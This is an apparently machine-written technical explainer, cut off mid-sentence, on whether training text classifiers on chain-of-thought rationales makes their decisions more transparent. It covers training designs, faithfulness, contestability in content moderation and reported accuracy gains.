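# Does training classifiers on chain-of-thought rationales make their reasoning more transparent?

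## What is rationale training, and what would make a classifier's reasoning transparent?

A text classifier is a program that gives a text one label from a fixed list, such as "hateful" or "not hateful". It ordinarily learns from examples that people have labelled. In rationale training, each example also includes a rationale, a written justification of the label. This often makes classifiers more accurate. Some researchers say it also makes them easier to understand, but that is a separate claim and is harder to check.

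Take a case from content moderation. Someone posts:

> A man on my bus called the driver a [slur]. Nobody should be using that word.

The correct label is "not hateful". A rationale might read: "The writer repeats the slur only to report what another person said. The writer condemns the word and attacks nobody." Label-only training would use the post and the label without the rationale.

Classifiers have long struggled with posts like this one. Philosophers distinguish using a word from mentioning it, and a person who objects to a slur often has to mention it. *Assessing How Hate, Counterspeech, and Toxicity Affect Hate Group Newcomers* (2024) gives the same example, a commenter who repeats a slur to say that it is unacceptable. It cites this as a reason why detectors mistake replies to hate for hate. For *HateCheck* (2020), Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues wrote 173 short test cases that denounce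 hateful statements by quoting them. The four models they tested correctly labelled between 15.6% and 79.8% of them. SiftNinja, the commercial filter with the top score, flags so little that it would seldom flag one of these cases by mistake. It caught only 7.9% of the plainest expressions of hatred.

Larger models have reduced the problem but have not eliminated it. In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 mistook mention for use in a fifth of the replies to hate speech it was given, though it called only 8.89% of such replies hateful. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (Zhang, Peng and Loftin, 2026) tested four models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, under a rule that exempted quoted or joking language unless it was severe, repeated or dominant. The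 models often flagged such language anyway. On one set of public comments, GPT-5.2 matched the reference labels 63% of the time, but those labels came from another model's scores and are approximate.

### How a language model becomes a classifier

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token, a word or part of a word. As it processes the bus post, it computes an internal state for each token, which is a long list of numbers. A final layer turns the latest state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. To make a classifier, engineers attach a different final layer, called a classification head, which turns the state into one score per label. *Dual-Head Reasoning Distillation* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses a small two-layer network as the classification head and feeds it the state at the last token of the input.

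The scores become probabilities by a standard formula. If $z_k$ is the score for label $k$, then

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

Suppose the head gives the bus post 2.0 for "hateful" and 0.5 for "not hateful". The probabilities are then about 82% and 18%, so the classifier wrongly labels the post hateful. The penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability on the correct label, here $-\ln 0.18 \approx 1.7$, and training adjusts the network's parameters to reduce it. This procedure doesn't take reasons into account, so if most training posts that contain the slur are hateful, a classifier that reacts only to the slur will do quite well.

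Some classifiers don't need a new head. ShieldGemma, Google's guard model (a classifier that judges whether a prompt to an AI system, or the system's response, is unsafe), receives a written policy along with the text. Its score comes from the relative likelihood of "Yes" and "No" as the next token (Chance and Chang, *Policy Over Purpose*, 2026). Another option is to have the model write a chain of thought, which is step-by-step text before its answer, and take the label from the end.

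People write rationales slowly, so developers often use a large model, called the teacher, to write them and then train another model, called the student, on the results. Xu and colleagues use Gemini 2.5 Flash as the teacher and models with three to eight billion parameters as students. Their prompt gives the teacher the correct label and asks for two to five sentences that justify it without stating it. For the bus post, the teacher would be justifying a label that somebody else had already chosen, so its rationale would be no evidence of how it would have judged the post unaided.

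Some student models write a rationale for every decision. Others use rationales only during training, as in the system of Xu and colleagues and in *LARF* (2026), a search-relevance system whose developers remove the rationale-writing part before deployment.

### From highlighted words to machine-written reasons

The idea is older than large language models, and it began as a way to save labelling effort. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, worked with film reviews labelled positive or negative. One of them went through 1,800 reviews and highlighted the words that justified each label. The team then made copies of each review with one highlighted phrase deleted, and required the classifier to be less sure of the label on the copy than on the original. For a positive review the condition was

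$$\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{v} \ge \mu,$$

where $\mathbf{x}$ records which words the review contains, $\mathbf{v}$ does the same for the copy, $\mathbf{w}$ holds the classifier's weights and $\mu$ is the required gap (the method tolerated some violations at a cost). Accuracy rose from 88.5% to 92.2%. On the bus post an annotator might highlight "nobody should be using that word", and training would push the classifier to give that phrase weight.

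This classifier was also easy to inspect, mainly because it was linear. It had one weight for each of 17,744 words and punctuation marks, so anyone could look up what a word contributed to a verdict. The same was true of the version trained without rationales, so the highlighting did little to make the model easier to inspect.

*e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) introduced free-text rationales on a large scale. In its inference task, a model decides whether the first of two sentences implies the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. Crowd workers received each pair with its label and explained the label in their own words. The team had good reason to want explanations, because a model could often get the label right without doing the task properly. A model that received only the second sentence still got 66 of 100 labels right by exploiting verbal cues. When a similar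 model had to produce explanations, about 7 of 100 were correct.

They then trained a model on the full pairs to predict a label and explain it. Label accuracy barely changed (83.96%, against 84.01% without explanations). The model labelled 80 of the first 100 test pairs correctly, and the team judged only 34.68% of its explanations for those 80 to be correct. The sample is small, but the gap is wide enough to show that a model can predict the right label and still explain it incorrectly.

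*Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?* (2023) says that rationale datasets were typically built by having annotators justify labels that were already fixed. It instead let annotators justify labels they chose themselves. The difference matters because a label does not determine the reason for it. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), which compares people's judgments of a statement against a text and against an image, includes cases where people gave the same label for different reasons, and others where they gave different labels for the same reason. Two moderators could both allow the bus post, one because the slur is a quotation and the other because the driver apparently does not belong to the group it insults. Because their reasons differ, they could disagree on another post.

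In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues, and separately Takeshi Kojima and colleagues, popularised chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a large model to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Kojima's version needed only the instruction "Let's think step by step". Large models could now write rationales in bulk, and researchers began to train smaller models on them.

The survey *Putting on the Thinking Hats* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) lists better interpretability among the benefits of training on chains of thought, while Xu and colleagues list reduced transparency among the risks of their own method. Both can be right, because the survey mostly covers models that write out their reasoning, and Xu's classifier writes nothing when it decides. Both claims also depend on what "transparency" means, and the word covers at least four different properties.

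### Four meanings of "transparent"

The least demanding standard of transparency is that the system gives an explanation. Many guard models do not. Chance and Chang audited three, ShieldGemma, WildGuard and LlamaGuard 3, that return a probability, a set of yes/no flags or a hazard category, with no free-text reasons. The person who wrote the bus post could read ShieldGemma's written policy and still not know which words in the post had counted against it. But this standard is too easy to meet, because a platform could attach the sentence "this post attacks a protected group" to every post that contains the slur.

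A stricter demand is that the explanation be faithful, meaning that it reflects what actually produced the decision. A plausible explanation is only one that people find convincing. For example, a classifier might pass the bus post and emit the two-sentence rationale above, when what tipped the verdict was the word "driver", which appeared mostly in harmless complaints about traffic in the training data. The rationale would describe the post accurately but misstate why the classifier passed it. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues propose replacing a stated reason with its opposite. If the answer stays the same, the reason was irrelevant to it.

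Their own definition of faithfulness also requires the reasoning to be sound and the explanation to disclose all the relevant causes. On that definition, "removed because the slur appears in it" would fail even if it described the classifier's behaviour exactly, since the presence of a slur is a poor reason to remove a post that condemns it. The narrower sense, accuracy about the cause, seems more useful for judging classifiers, because someone whose post was removed benefits a good deal from knowing the real reason, even if it is a bad one.

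There is some evidence that a model's explanation and its verdict can change independently. Chance and Chang gave models 300 posts containing slurs and asked whether each use was derogatory or reclaimed (used in a friendly or proud way by members of the group the word targets). Adding explicit definitions to the prompt changed how the models justified their decisions more than how they made them. The result applies only loosely here, because the models were older, such as GPT-4o, and reclaimed slurs are a related but different problem from quoted slurs.

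Transparency can also mean that a person who has read the explanation can predict what the model will do. A reader told that "the writer repeats the slur only to report what another person said" would expect the bus post to pass with a different slur in it, and to fail if its last sentence became "He was right." Anyone with access to the classifier can test both predictions. Barez and colleagues connect this property to completeness, because an explanation that leaves out a relevant cause is a poor basis for predicting the next case. Yet people can also predict a model without an explanation. A moderator who has watched a crude filter delete every post with the slur can predict that it will delete the bus post.

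An explanation can determine a classifier's verdict and still be useless for predicting its verdicts on other posts. In some classifiers, a selector picks out words from the text and a second component decides from those words alone. Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*, point out that the selector may encode the label in its choice, for instance by picking a particular kind of token. Suppose it picks a full stop whenever the post is acceptable. The full stop would then determine the second component's output, but the selector would already have classified the post. The highlighted full stop would not show a reader how the selector did this, so it would not help them predict the verdict on the next post.

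The last property is inspectability, the extent to which people can read the basis of a decision from the model's internal states and confirm it by intervening on them. In a linear model, the weights are enough. In a language model with billions of parameters, researchers may train a probe, a simple model that reads specific information from the internal states, such as whether the slur in the bus post is a quotation. If the probe succeeds, the information is present, but the classifier may not use it. To check, the researchers would alter the state so that the slur registers as the writer's own word, leave the rest unchanged, and see whether the verdict changes. Barez and colleagues call for causal tests of this kind to back up written reasoning. A classifier could pass them all without giving any written explanation to the person whose post it removed, and that person could not run the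 tests without access to the model's internals.

### Why a readable reason is not enough to contest a decision

Xu and colleagues name loss of contestability as a risk alongside reduced transparency, but they don't define the term. Contestability is the ability of an affected person to challenge a decision on its grounds and have it reconsidered. It depends on more than text, regardless of any legal duty to explain.

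Suppose the platform removes the bus post with the notice "this post attacks a protected group". The author replies that she was quoting someone in order to object. If the notice gives the classifier's actual reason, her reply identifies an error the platform can fix. If the classifier reacted only to the slur, she has rebutted a reason that played no part in the decision, and even if this post is restored, her next one may be removed for the same cause. She also needs to know the rule, and someone with the authority to reverse the decision has to read her reply. Xu and colleagues recognize this when they propose human review and appeals for high-stakes uses.

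Contestability does not always require a faithful explanation. A human reviewer can read the bus post, apply the rule and restore the post without knowing why the classifier objected. This corrects one decision but does not change the classifier, and it works only where authors appeal and reviewers have time to consider the appeals. To fix repeated errors, somebody has to find out what the classifier responds to, using a faithful explanation, systematic tests of its behaviour or an examination of its internals.

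Higher accuracy does not show which of the four properties, if any, rationale training improves. A student model trained on the bus-post rationale and thousands like it might learn to represent whether a slur is quoted, which would make it both more accurate and easier to probe. It might instead learn the stock phrases people use to condemn slurs, and score just as well until someone condemns one in unfamiliar words. In either case, if the developers have removed the part that writes rationales, the person who wrote the post will receive the same label with no explanation.

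## How do rationales enter training, and does the decision pass through them?

Developers can put a rationale before the label, after it, in a separate training task or in the input. The placement determines whether the trained classifier's decision can depend on a written rationale. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), which compares ways to train classifiers that detect unsafe prompts, describes the placement of rationales as unsettled.

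Below, $x$ is the input, $y$ the correct label and $r$ the rationale. Label-only training raises the probability $P(y \mid x)$ and does not use $r$.

### Rationale before the label

In the most familiar design, a language model learns to write the rationale first and the label second. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, trained LLaMA-2-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, in this way. The penalty for one example is

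$$-\sum_t \log P(r_t \mid x, r_{<t}) \;-\; \log P(y \mid x, r),$$

where $r_t$ is the rationale's $t$-th token and $r_{<t}$ is the part of the rationale before it. The last term makes the label conditional on the rationale. During training the model reads the teacher's rationale before it predicts the label, and after deployment it reads its own.

Given the bus post, such a model might write "The writer repeats the slur only to report what another person said" and then choose a label with that sentence in its context. If it had written "The writer insults the driver", it would probably have chosen "hateful". *Distilling Reasoning Ability from Large Language Models with Adaptive Thinking* (2024) points out that the rationale usually reveals the answer, so the model comes to rely on it more than on the input. A small error or an irrelevant remark in the rationale can then lead to the wrong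 label.

The label may depend only partly on the rationale. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) examined a medical question-answering model with this design and found that, before writing anything, the model already gave its eventual answer an average probability of 0.64 among four options. Voting makes the label depend even less on any one rationale. Zhu and colleagues had their model write ten rationales for each question and took the most common answer. If the model cleared the bus post in seven of ten rationales, the platform would have seven explanations for one verdict, none of which produced it alone.

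Long rationales also cause a problem in training, because software commonly averages the penalty over all tokens. In *Safety Through Reasoning*, Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025) trained guard models at NVIDIA to reason before giving safety labels, and the full-length rationales averaged about 300 tokens. A one-token label after such a rationale would make up about 0.3% of the average. *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (2025) warns that long rationales can outweigh the labels in this way, so the overall penalty looks low even though the model has learned the labels badly. Sreedhar and colleagues also tried one-sentence rationales of about 15 tokens, which would raise the label's share to about 6%.

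### Rationale after the label

If the label comes first, the penalty becomes

$$-\log P(y \mid x) \;-\; \sum_t \log P(r_t \mid x, y, r_{<t}).$$

When the label comes before the rationale, the label term no longer contains $r$. The model chooses the label before it writes the rationale, so the rationale is a post-hoc explanation, and an operator can stop the model as soon as the label appears. Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024), in *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, compared the two orders on three small language models. One of their label-first training targets gives the answer "B" and then explains that friction is higher on rougher surfaces. They point out that a model trained this way doesn't need to write the explanation when it is used.

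*Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* does not measure the accuracy of label-then-rationale output separately from label-only output, because the model generates the label before the rationale. The e-SNLI model of Camburu and colleagues also put the label first, and it often gave a wrong explanation for a correct label.

The rationale can still improve the label in this design, but only by changing the model's weights during training. *Distilling Reasoning Ability from Large Language Models with Adaptive Thinking* suggests that the rationale amplifies errors, because a model that picks the wrong answer will generate a rationale that supports it, which takes its text further from the teacher's and increases the penalty. This explanation is hard to reconcile with standard training, where the model predicts the rationale from the correct label in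 the training data rather than its own answer. A simpler possibility is that learning to predict the rationale trains some of the same computations that the model uses to predict the label.

### Two tasks with one set of weights

Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Step-by-Step!*, separated the label and the rationale completely. Their teacher was PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters, and their students were T5 models with between 220 million and 11 billion. Each training input appears once with a prefix that asks for the label and once with a prefix that asks for the rationale. For the bus post, the target is "not hateful" under the first prefix and the two-sentence rationale under the second. The combined loss is

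$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{label}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rationale}},$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much the rationale task counts. At inference, developers use only the label prefix. (Sreedhar and colleagues' dual-mode guard model uses a similar prefix to turn written reasoning on or off.)

The model performs the two tasks in separate runs, and neither run receives the other's output. The student could label the bus post "hateful" under one prefix and write "the writer condemns the word" under the other, and the conflict would not affect either output. *SCOTT* (2023) argues that in label-first and two-task designs the rationale does not affect the decision, so it is not guaranteed to be faithful. Its training method for question answering therefore puts the rationale first.

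Hsieh and colleagues also considered giving the student the rationale as extra input, so that it would predict $y$ from both $x$ and $r$. They rejected this because a large model would then have to write a rationale for every new input, even after deployment.

### Rationale in the input, during training only

Karki, Kafle and Ghimire (2026), in *ShriNep@EEUCA 2026*, avoid that drawback by leaving the rationale out at inference. Their system, RAKSHAK, sorts chat messages from the game World of Tanks into six categories, from non-toxic to extremism. In training, it can receive a message followed by a separator and a rationale written by Qwen2.5-14B, a 14-billion-parameter language model, but at inference it receives only the message.

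RAKSHAK is built on DeBERTa, which reads text in both directions, so during training the state its classification head uses can contain information from the rationale. The loss has terms for the six-way label, for grouping messages with the same label and for detecting the two rarest categories. It has no term for the rationale because the network never has to predict one.

The network therefore gets one kind of input in training and another at inference. The paper's sample rationale makes the problem worse because it names the answer, calling the message an instance of "Label 1 (Insults and Flaming)". A network trained on such rationales can score well in training by copying the label while learning little about the message, but at inference it has no label to copy. Karki and colleagues acknowledge the change of input and say they cannot separate the effect of the rationales from that of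 the system's other additions.

The mismatch may be milder than it sounds, because the team generated rationales for only 5,000 of the 59,284 training examples. If the rest went in as plain messages, the network trained mostly on messages without rationales. But the team favoured rarer categories when choosing those 5,000, so the presence of a rationale was a clue that the category was rare, and that clue is also missing at inference.

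Karki and colleagues say they based their method on that of Hsieh and colleagues, which they describe as joining rationales to inputs. Hsieh and colleagues had rejected an option close to that. Karki and colleagues suggest an extra head that predicts the rationale as a cleaner alternative for future work, but Xu and colleagues had already published a system much like that.

### Dual-Head Reasoning Distillation

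The method of Xu and colleagues, Dual-Head Reasoning Distillation (DHRD), attaches two outputs to one language model. Each training example is a single sequence,

$$s = (x,\; m_1,\; r,\; m_2,\; y),$$

where $m_1$ is a marker that opens the rationale and $m_2$ a marker that opens the answer. The classification head reads the state at the last token of $x$, just before $m_1$. The reasoning head predicts each next token in the sequence, including the tokens of the input itself. Despite its name, the reasoning head is no new component: it is the layer that the language model already used to predict text.

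Each head has its own loss. For one example, if $p_y$ is the probability that the classification head gives the correct label and $L$ is the length of the sequence,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}} = -\log p_y, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{reason}} = -\frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{t=1}^{L-1} \log P(s_{t+1} \mid s_1,\dots,s_t).$$

Training minimises a weighted sum,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reason}}.$$

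With $\alpha = 0$, the model is an ordinary classifier. With $\beta = 0$, it writes a rationale and then a label, and Xu and colleagues tested that version too. They chose $\alpha = \beta = 1$ for three of their four models and $\alpha = 0.5$ for the fourth, Qwen3-4B. The classification loss has its own weight, so a long rationale cannot dilute it, as would happen if the loss were averaged over all tokens.

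Most of the network stays fixed. Xu and colleagues use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves each large weight matrix $W$ as it was and adds a small correction, so that the model computes with

$$W' = W + 2BA.$$

The matrices $B$ and $A$ are narrow (rank 16), so they hold few numbers. Training changes only these corrections and the classification head. Only the classification loss updates the head, so whatever the model learns from predicting rationales must enter through the corrections.

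At inference the model receives only $x$ and produces the label with the classification head, without running the reasoning head. With Llama-3.1-8B, Xu and colleagues measured about 415 classifications per second this way, compared with about 4 when the model wrote out its reasoning.

*CLSGen* (2026) describes a similar system, which also places a two-layer head on the last input token and adds the head's loss to a language-modelling loss, in this case on an explanation followed by a written label. The system can still write both at inference, so it can give two verdicts on one post, one from the head and one in the text, and these may differ. The explanation may also not match the written label, which is why *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* says that researchers have to test whether the two agree.

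### The bus post, token by token

Suppose the platform trains DHRD on the bus post and adds the question "Is the post hateful?" to the input. Counting each word and punctuation mark as one token (real models divide text a little differently), the training sequence has 48 tokens:

| Positions | Content |
|---|---|
| 1–18 | A man on my bus called the driver a [slur]. Nobody should be using that word. |
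| 19–23 | Is the post hateful? |
| 24 | Marker that opens the rationale |
| 25–46 | The writer repeats the slur only to report what another person said. The writer condemns the word and attacks nobody. |
| 47 | Marker that opens the answer |
| 48 | No |

The model processes the sequence through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets every position collect information from other positions. In the models Xu and colleagues use, each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, so position 10 can draw on positions 1 to 10.

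The classification head reads the final state at position 23, the question mark. If its scores are the same as in the earlier example, the classification loss is about 1.7.

The reasoning head makes 47 predictions, one for each token after the first. Of these, 22 are for the rest of the post and the question, 22 for the rationale, two for the markers and one for the word "No". If their average penalty were 2.1, the total loss with both weights at 1 would be $1.7 + 2.1 = 3.8$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, it would be $1.7 + 0.5 \times 2.1 = 2.75$.

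At position 31 the model has processed "The writer repeats the slur only to", and the next token is "report". Attention lets it use the post, where "called" at position 6 shows that somebody else used the slur. If the model gives "report" a low probability, training propagates the error back through those attention links and adjusts the weights that processed the post. The same weights produce the state at position 23. After many examples, they may get better at detecting who used a slur, and the classification head can then use that information. But the model might learn only that "report" often follows "only to" in the teacher's prose, which would not help it predict the label.

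However much training changes the weights, the state at position 23 cannot contain the rationale. To see why, write $h_t^{(\ell)}$ for the state at position $t$ after layer $\ell$. Each layer computes

$$h_t^{(\ell)} = F^{(\ell)}\big(h_1^{(\ell-1)},\dots,h_t^{(\ell-1)}\big),$$

so a state depends only on states at the same position or earlier in the layer below. Before the first layer, the state at each position depends only on the token there. The first layer's state at position 23 therefore depends only on tokens 1 to 23, the second layer's state depends only on first-layer states with the same property, and so on to the top. The rationale starts at position 25. Anyone could replace it with a cake recipe, keep the weights fixed, and get exactly the same scores from the classification head.

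Xu and colleagues deliberately kept backward-looking attention so that information from later tokens would not leak into the classifier. In a model that attends in both directions, position 23 could carry information from the rationale and even from the word "No" at position 48. The head could then rely on the answer during training, although the answer would be absent in use. RAKSHAK's head may have this problem. Even with backward-looking attention, the head would have access to the answer if it read position 48 instead of position 23.

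Xu and colleagues pad the classification text and the explanation text separately, which suggests that the software may process the post twice, once alone and once with the rationale attached. The argument holds even if it does, because the state at position 23 is the same in both passes, apart from the random noise that training adds.

At inference the sequence stops at position 23, and there is no hidden copy of the rationale to read out. The rationale affected the verdict only by changing the weights during training, as any other training example does. The sentence "The writer repeats the slur only to report what another person said" was not part of the computation that produced the label, which matters when the post's author asks why the platform removed the post.

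### Where the rationales come from

The teacher in DHRD receives the correct label before it writes. The prompt forbids "Yes", "No", "True", "False" and their synonyms in the explanation, and the teacher gives its answer on a separate line. This keeps the explanation from stating the label, but its content can still reveal it, as "attacks nobody" does in the bus-post rationale.

A rationale of this kind can be sound, but the teacher would also have to justify a mistaken label. If an annotator had wrongly marked the bus post hateful, a capable teacher asked to justify that label might write that the post "exposes readers to a demeaning word". The student would then learn from both the wrong label and a fluent defence of it.

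Sreedhar and colleagues gave their teacher, DeepSeek-R1, the safety categories, the exchange to classify and the correct labels, and told it not to mention the labels. They read 100 of the rationales and found that the teacher often mentioned the labels anyway, repeated itself and added padding. They then filtered and regenerated the rationales, using pattern matching and a language model as judge. This filtering removes the visible signs that the teacher knew the answer, but doesn't change the fact that it did. The student learns to write what looks like open inquiry by imitating text written with the label already given. This matters more for a guard model that writes its reasoning before the label than for DHRD, where the label never depends on the text.

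*Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compared two training procedures that differed only in whether the teacher was shown the answer. Showing the answer lowered the student's score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, by 16.2 points. Most of the loss came from rationales that stated the answer early instead of deriving it. Instructing the teacher to derive the answer before stating it recovered about two-thirds of the loss. The size of the effect may differ in moderation, where a rationale can be two sentences long and there is often nothing to derive. But the experiment shows that a correct final answer does not guarantee that the rationale is useful.

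Zhu and colleagues had their teacher, GPT-3.5, write a rationale and then an answer without seeing the correct one. If its answer was wrong, it tried again, up to ten times. They kept only rationales that led to the correct answer. Here the rationale comes before the teacher's answer and may have helped to produce it. The procedure also partly protects against bad labels. If an annotator had wrongly labeled the bus post hateful and the teacher kept labeling it not hateful, the example would be dropped.

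The retries weaken that protection. If the teacher has probability $q$ of reaching the listed label on each independent attempt, it will reach it at least once in ten with probability

$$1-(1-q)^{10}.$$

For $q = 0.2$ that is about 89%. So a teacher that misjudges a correctly labelled post four times out of five will usually supply a rationale for it. That rationale may come from a lucky attempt, since bad reasoning can easily lead to the right label when there are only two. The examples that drop out are the ones the teacher most often misjudges, whereas a teacher that sees the label can supply a rationale for every example.

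To check quality, Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4o judge 360 of the rationales, and it marked only one as unhelpful. That rationale was for a review by a customer who found one program so easy that he had no use for another bundled with it. The official label was negative, and the rationale supported it. GPT-4o's explanation was that having no use for a program does not mean having had a bad experience with it. A human reviewer overruled GPT-4o, though its explanation seems reasonable. The check also asked whether each rationale helped to reach the given answer, so a persuasive but mistaken argument could pass.

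Hsieh and colleagues prompt PaLM with a few worked examples to produce a label and a rationale together, again without giving it the correct answer. When human labels are available, the student is trained on those labels and PaLM's rationales. These can conflict. For example, a person may have labeled the bus post as not hateful while PaLM's rationale explained why it was hateful.

Researchers can test how much seeing the correct label affects the rationale a teacher model writes. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026), which studies how models judge whether an image is persuasive, raises the worry that rationales written to fit a label are only plausible post-hoc justifications. It compares them with rationales the same teachers wrote without the label. To keep the comparison fair, it includes only cases where the teacher reached the correct label unaided. This excludes cases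 where seeing the label would have changed the teacher's answer, which are the cases where the rationale is most likely to be invented. A second test examines the teacher's own grounds more directly by altering the part of the image that the rationale cites and checking whether the teacher's judgment changes.

### The designs compared

| Design | Training target | What runs at inference | Can the label depend on the written rationale? |
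|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale before label (Zhu and colleagues; Sreedhar and colleagues) | $r$, then $y$ | The model writes $r$, then $y$ | Yes |
| Rationale after label (Wadhwa and colleagues) | $y$, then $r$ | The model gives $y$; $r$ is optional | No |
| Two tasks chosen by prefix (Hsieh and colleagues) | $y$ or $r$, with a weighted sum of losses | The label task only | No |
| Rationale in the training input (Karki and colleagues) | $y$, from $x$ and sometimes $r$ | The classification head, on $x$ alone | Only during training |
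| DHRD (Xu and colleagues) | $y$ from the classification head, plus every next token of the full sequence | The classification head, on $x$ alone | No |

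## How much accuracy do rationales add, and on which tasks?

Training on rationales typically adds a point or two to a classifier's score when the classifier answers without writing one. When it has to write a rationale first, the results range from very large gains on arithmetic to losses on many ordinary classification tasks.

Xu and colleagues tested DHRD, which learns from rationales but decides with a classification head alone, on seven tasks from SuperGLUE, a standard set of language-understanding tests. Compared with label-only training, DHRD raised the average score for all four models tested, by 0.65% to 5.47% in relative terms. The table shows the change on each task, in points out of 100.

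| Task | What the model judges | Training examples | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | The answer to a yes/no question about a passage | 9,427 | +0.4 | +1.1 | +0.2 | +0.6 |
| CB | Whether a passage implies a statement | 250 | +5.95 | +4.85 | −3.2 | +0.25 |
| COPA | Which cause or effect is more plausible | 400 | +1.6 | −0.6 | +17.0 | +0.4 |
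| MultiRC | Whether an answer about a paragraph is correct | 27,243 | +0.45 | +0.4 | +3.95 | +0.4 |
| RTE | Whether one text implies another | 2,490 | +0.8 | 0.0 | +3.4 | +0.4 |
| WiC | Whether a word has the same sense in two sentences | 5,428 | −0.2 | +1.5 | +4.9 | 0.0 |
| WSC | Whether a pronoun refers to a given person or thing | 554 | −0.4 | +0.7 | +3.4 | +1.8 |
| Average | | | +1.23 | +1.14 | +4.24 | +0.55 |

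Both eight-billion-parameter models scored higher than their teacher, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which averaged 86.40. This is weak evidence that the rationales helped, because the teacher had no training on these tasks and label-only training had already brought Llama-3.1-8B to 86.29.

### Two small datasets supply most of the gain

Llama-3.1-8B's seven changes add up to 8.6 points, and CB's share of that is

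$$\frac{5.95}{8.6} \approx 69\%.$$

Average accuracy on the other six tasks rose by only 0.44 points. CB also accounts for 61% of Qwen3-8B's gain. CB's test set has 250 items, so Llama-3.1-8B's increase from 90.0% to 94.8% on it amounts to twelve more correct answers.

F1, the other half of the CB score, rose from 81.9 to 89.0. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the model's flags that are correct) and recall (the share of items it should flag that it does flag). Xu and colleagues describe an 8.7% improvement in accuracy on CB for both larger models, but that figure matches the relative rise in F1.

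Llama-3.2-3B gained the most of the four models, but COPA accounts for 17.0 of the 29.65 points it gained across the seven tasks, or 57%. With label-only training, it scored 72.2 on COPA, while the other three models scored at least 92.4. A single label-only run that went badly would produce this pattern. Xu and colleagues ran each setting only once because of limited computing resources, so they can't rule that out. The model still gained an average of 2.1 points on the other six tasks.

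CB, which has 250 test items, also shows how unstable the averages are. For Qwen3-4B, Xu and colleagues tried giving the rationale loss the same weight as the classification loss. The other six tasks rose by about 0.7 points on average, but CB fell by 10.25, which pulled the overall average below that of label-only training. They chose half the weight for this model instead.

The results across settings are better evidence of a real gain. Xu and colleagues tried three combinations of loss weights on each of four models, and ten of the twelve averages beat label-only training. The weakest setting for each model changed the average by +0.17%, +0.87%, +0.40% and −2.17%. A small benefit therefore seems likely, but the size of the headline figures depends on the choice of weights and on one or two tasks.

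Xu and colleagues conclude that rationales help most on tasks about implication and cause (CB, RTE and COPA). But CB and COPA also have the smallest training sets of the seven tasks. RTE, an implication task with about ten times as many training examples as CB, gained less than a point on three of the four models. Training set size could explain the pattern just as well as task type. WSC doesn't fit either explanation neatly, since it has only 554 training examples and gained little on the larger models.

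*Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2022) tested whether training models to write rationales makes them rely less on misleading cues, such as the slur in the bus post. This training often helped when data was scarce and tended to hurt when data was plentiful, though the effect varied with the model and the content of the rationales. The result offers some support for the role of data, but it applies less directly to DHRD because those models wrote rationales as part of their output.

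### Large gains on arithmetic, losses on classification

Zhu and colleagues ran a broader comparison on 18 tasks, with 20,000 training examples for each. They trained one copy of LLaMA-2-7B to write a rationale before its answer and a second copy on the answers alone. Rationales raised accuracy by more than 40 points on each of four arithmetic datasets. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the gain was 50.9 points. Rationales also improved accuracy on two sets of science-exam questions.

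Accuracy fell on 11 of the 18 tasks. The largest loss with a reported figure was 9.2 points on QQP, where the model judges whether two questions from Quora mean the same thing. The loss was 0.2 points on CR, which asks whether a customer review is positive or negative. Accuracy also fell on WiC and on Winogrande, a test of reference similar to WSC.

Seven tasks did not lose accuracy. Six are the arithmetic and science-exam sets, and the seventh appears to be CREAK, a set of true-or-false claims, because Zhu and colleagues group it with GSM8K in a later experiment. If so, then by elimination the tasks that lost accuracy are CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, and all ten of the tasks on sentiment, topic, paraphrase, implication, word sense and reference. CB is one of those ten, so it lost accuracy here despite gaining the most with DHRD on the larger models.

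Some of the loss came from the training settings. When the team searched for better learning rates and training lengths, the loss on QQP shrank from 9.2 points to 4.7, while the loss on CR grew to 0.6. The direction of the effect was more consistent than its size. It stayed the same with other prompts, and rationales still harmed some tasks with other students and stronger teachers. But all the students date from 2023, and newer models may write better rationales.

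Zhu and colleagues explain the pattern by task difficulty, with rationales helping more on tasks that are harder for a label-only model. They fitted a straight line to the results. The printed equation has a positive slope, but the trend they describe requires a negative one. With a negative slope, the line predicts that rationales stop helping once label-only accuracy reaches about 84%. Part of this trend is unavoidable, since a model that already scores 95% can gain at most five points. The four arithmetic sets also strongly influence the line because their gains are very large.

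### Calibration

A classifier's confidence is useful to a platform only if it matches how often the classifier is right. For instance, the platform might remove posts automatically above 95% confidence and send the rest to a moderator. Calibration error measures the mismatch. Zhu and colleagues sorted predictions into ten bins by confidence and computed

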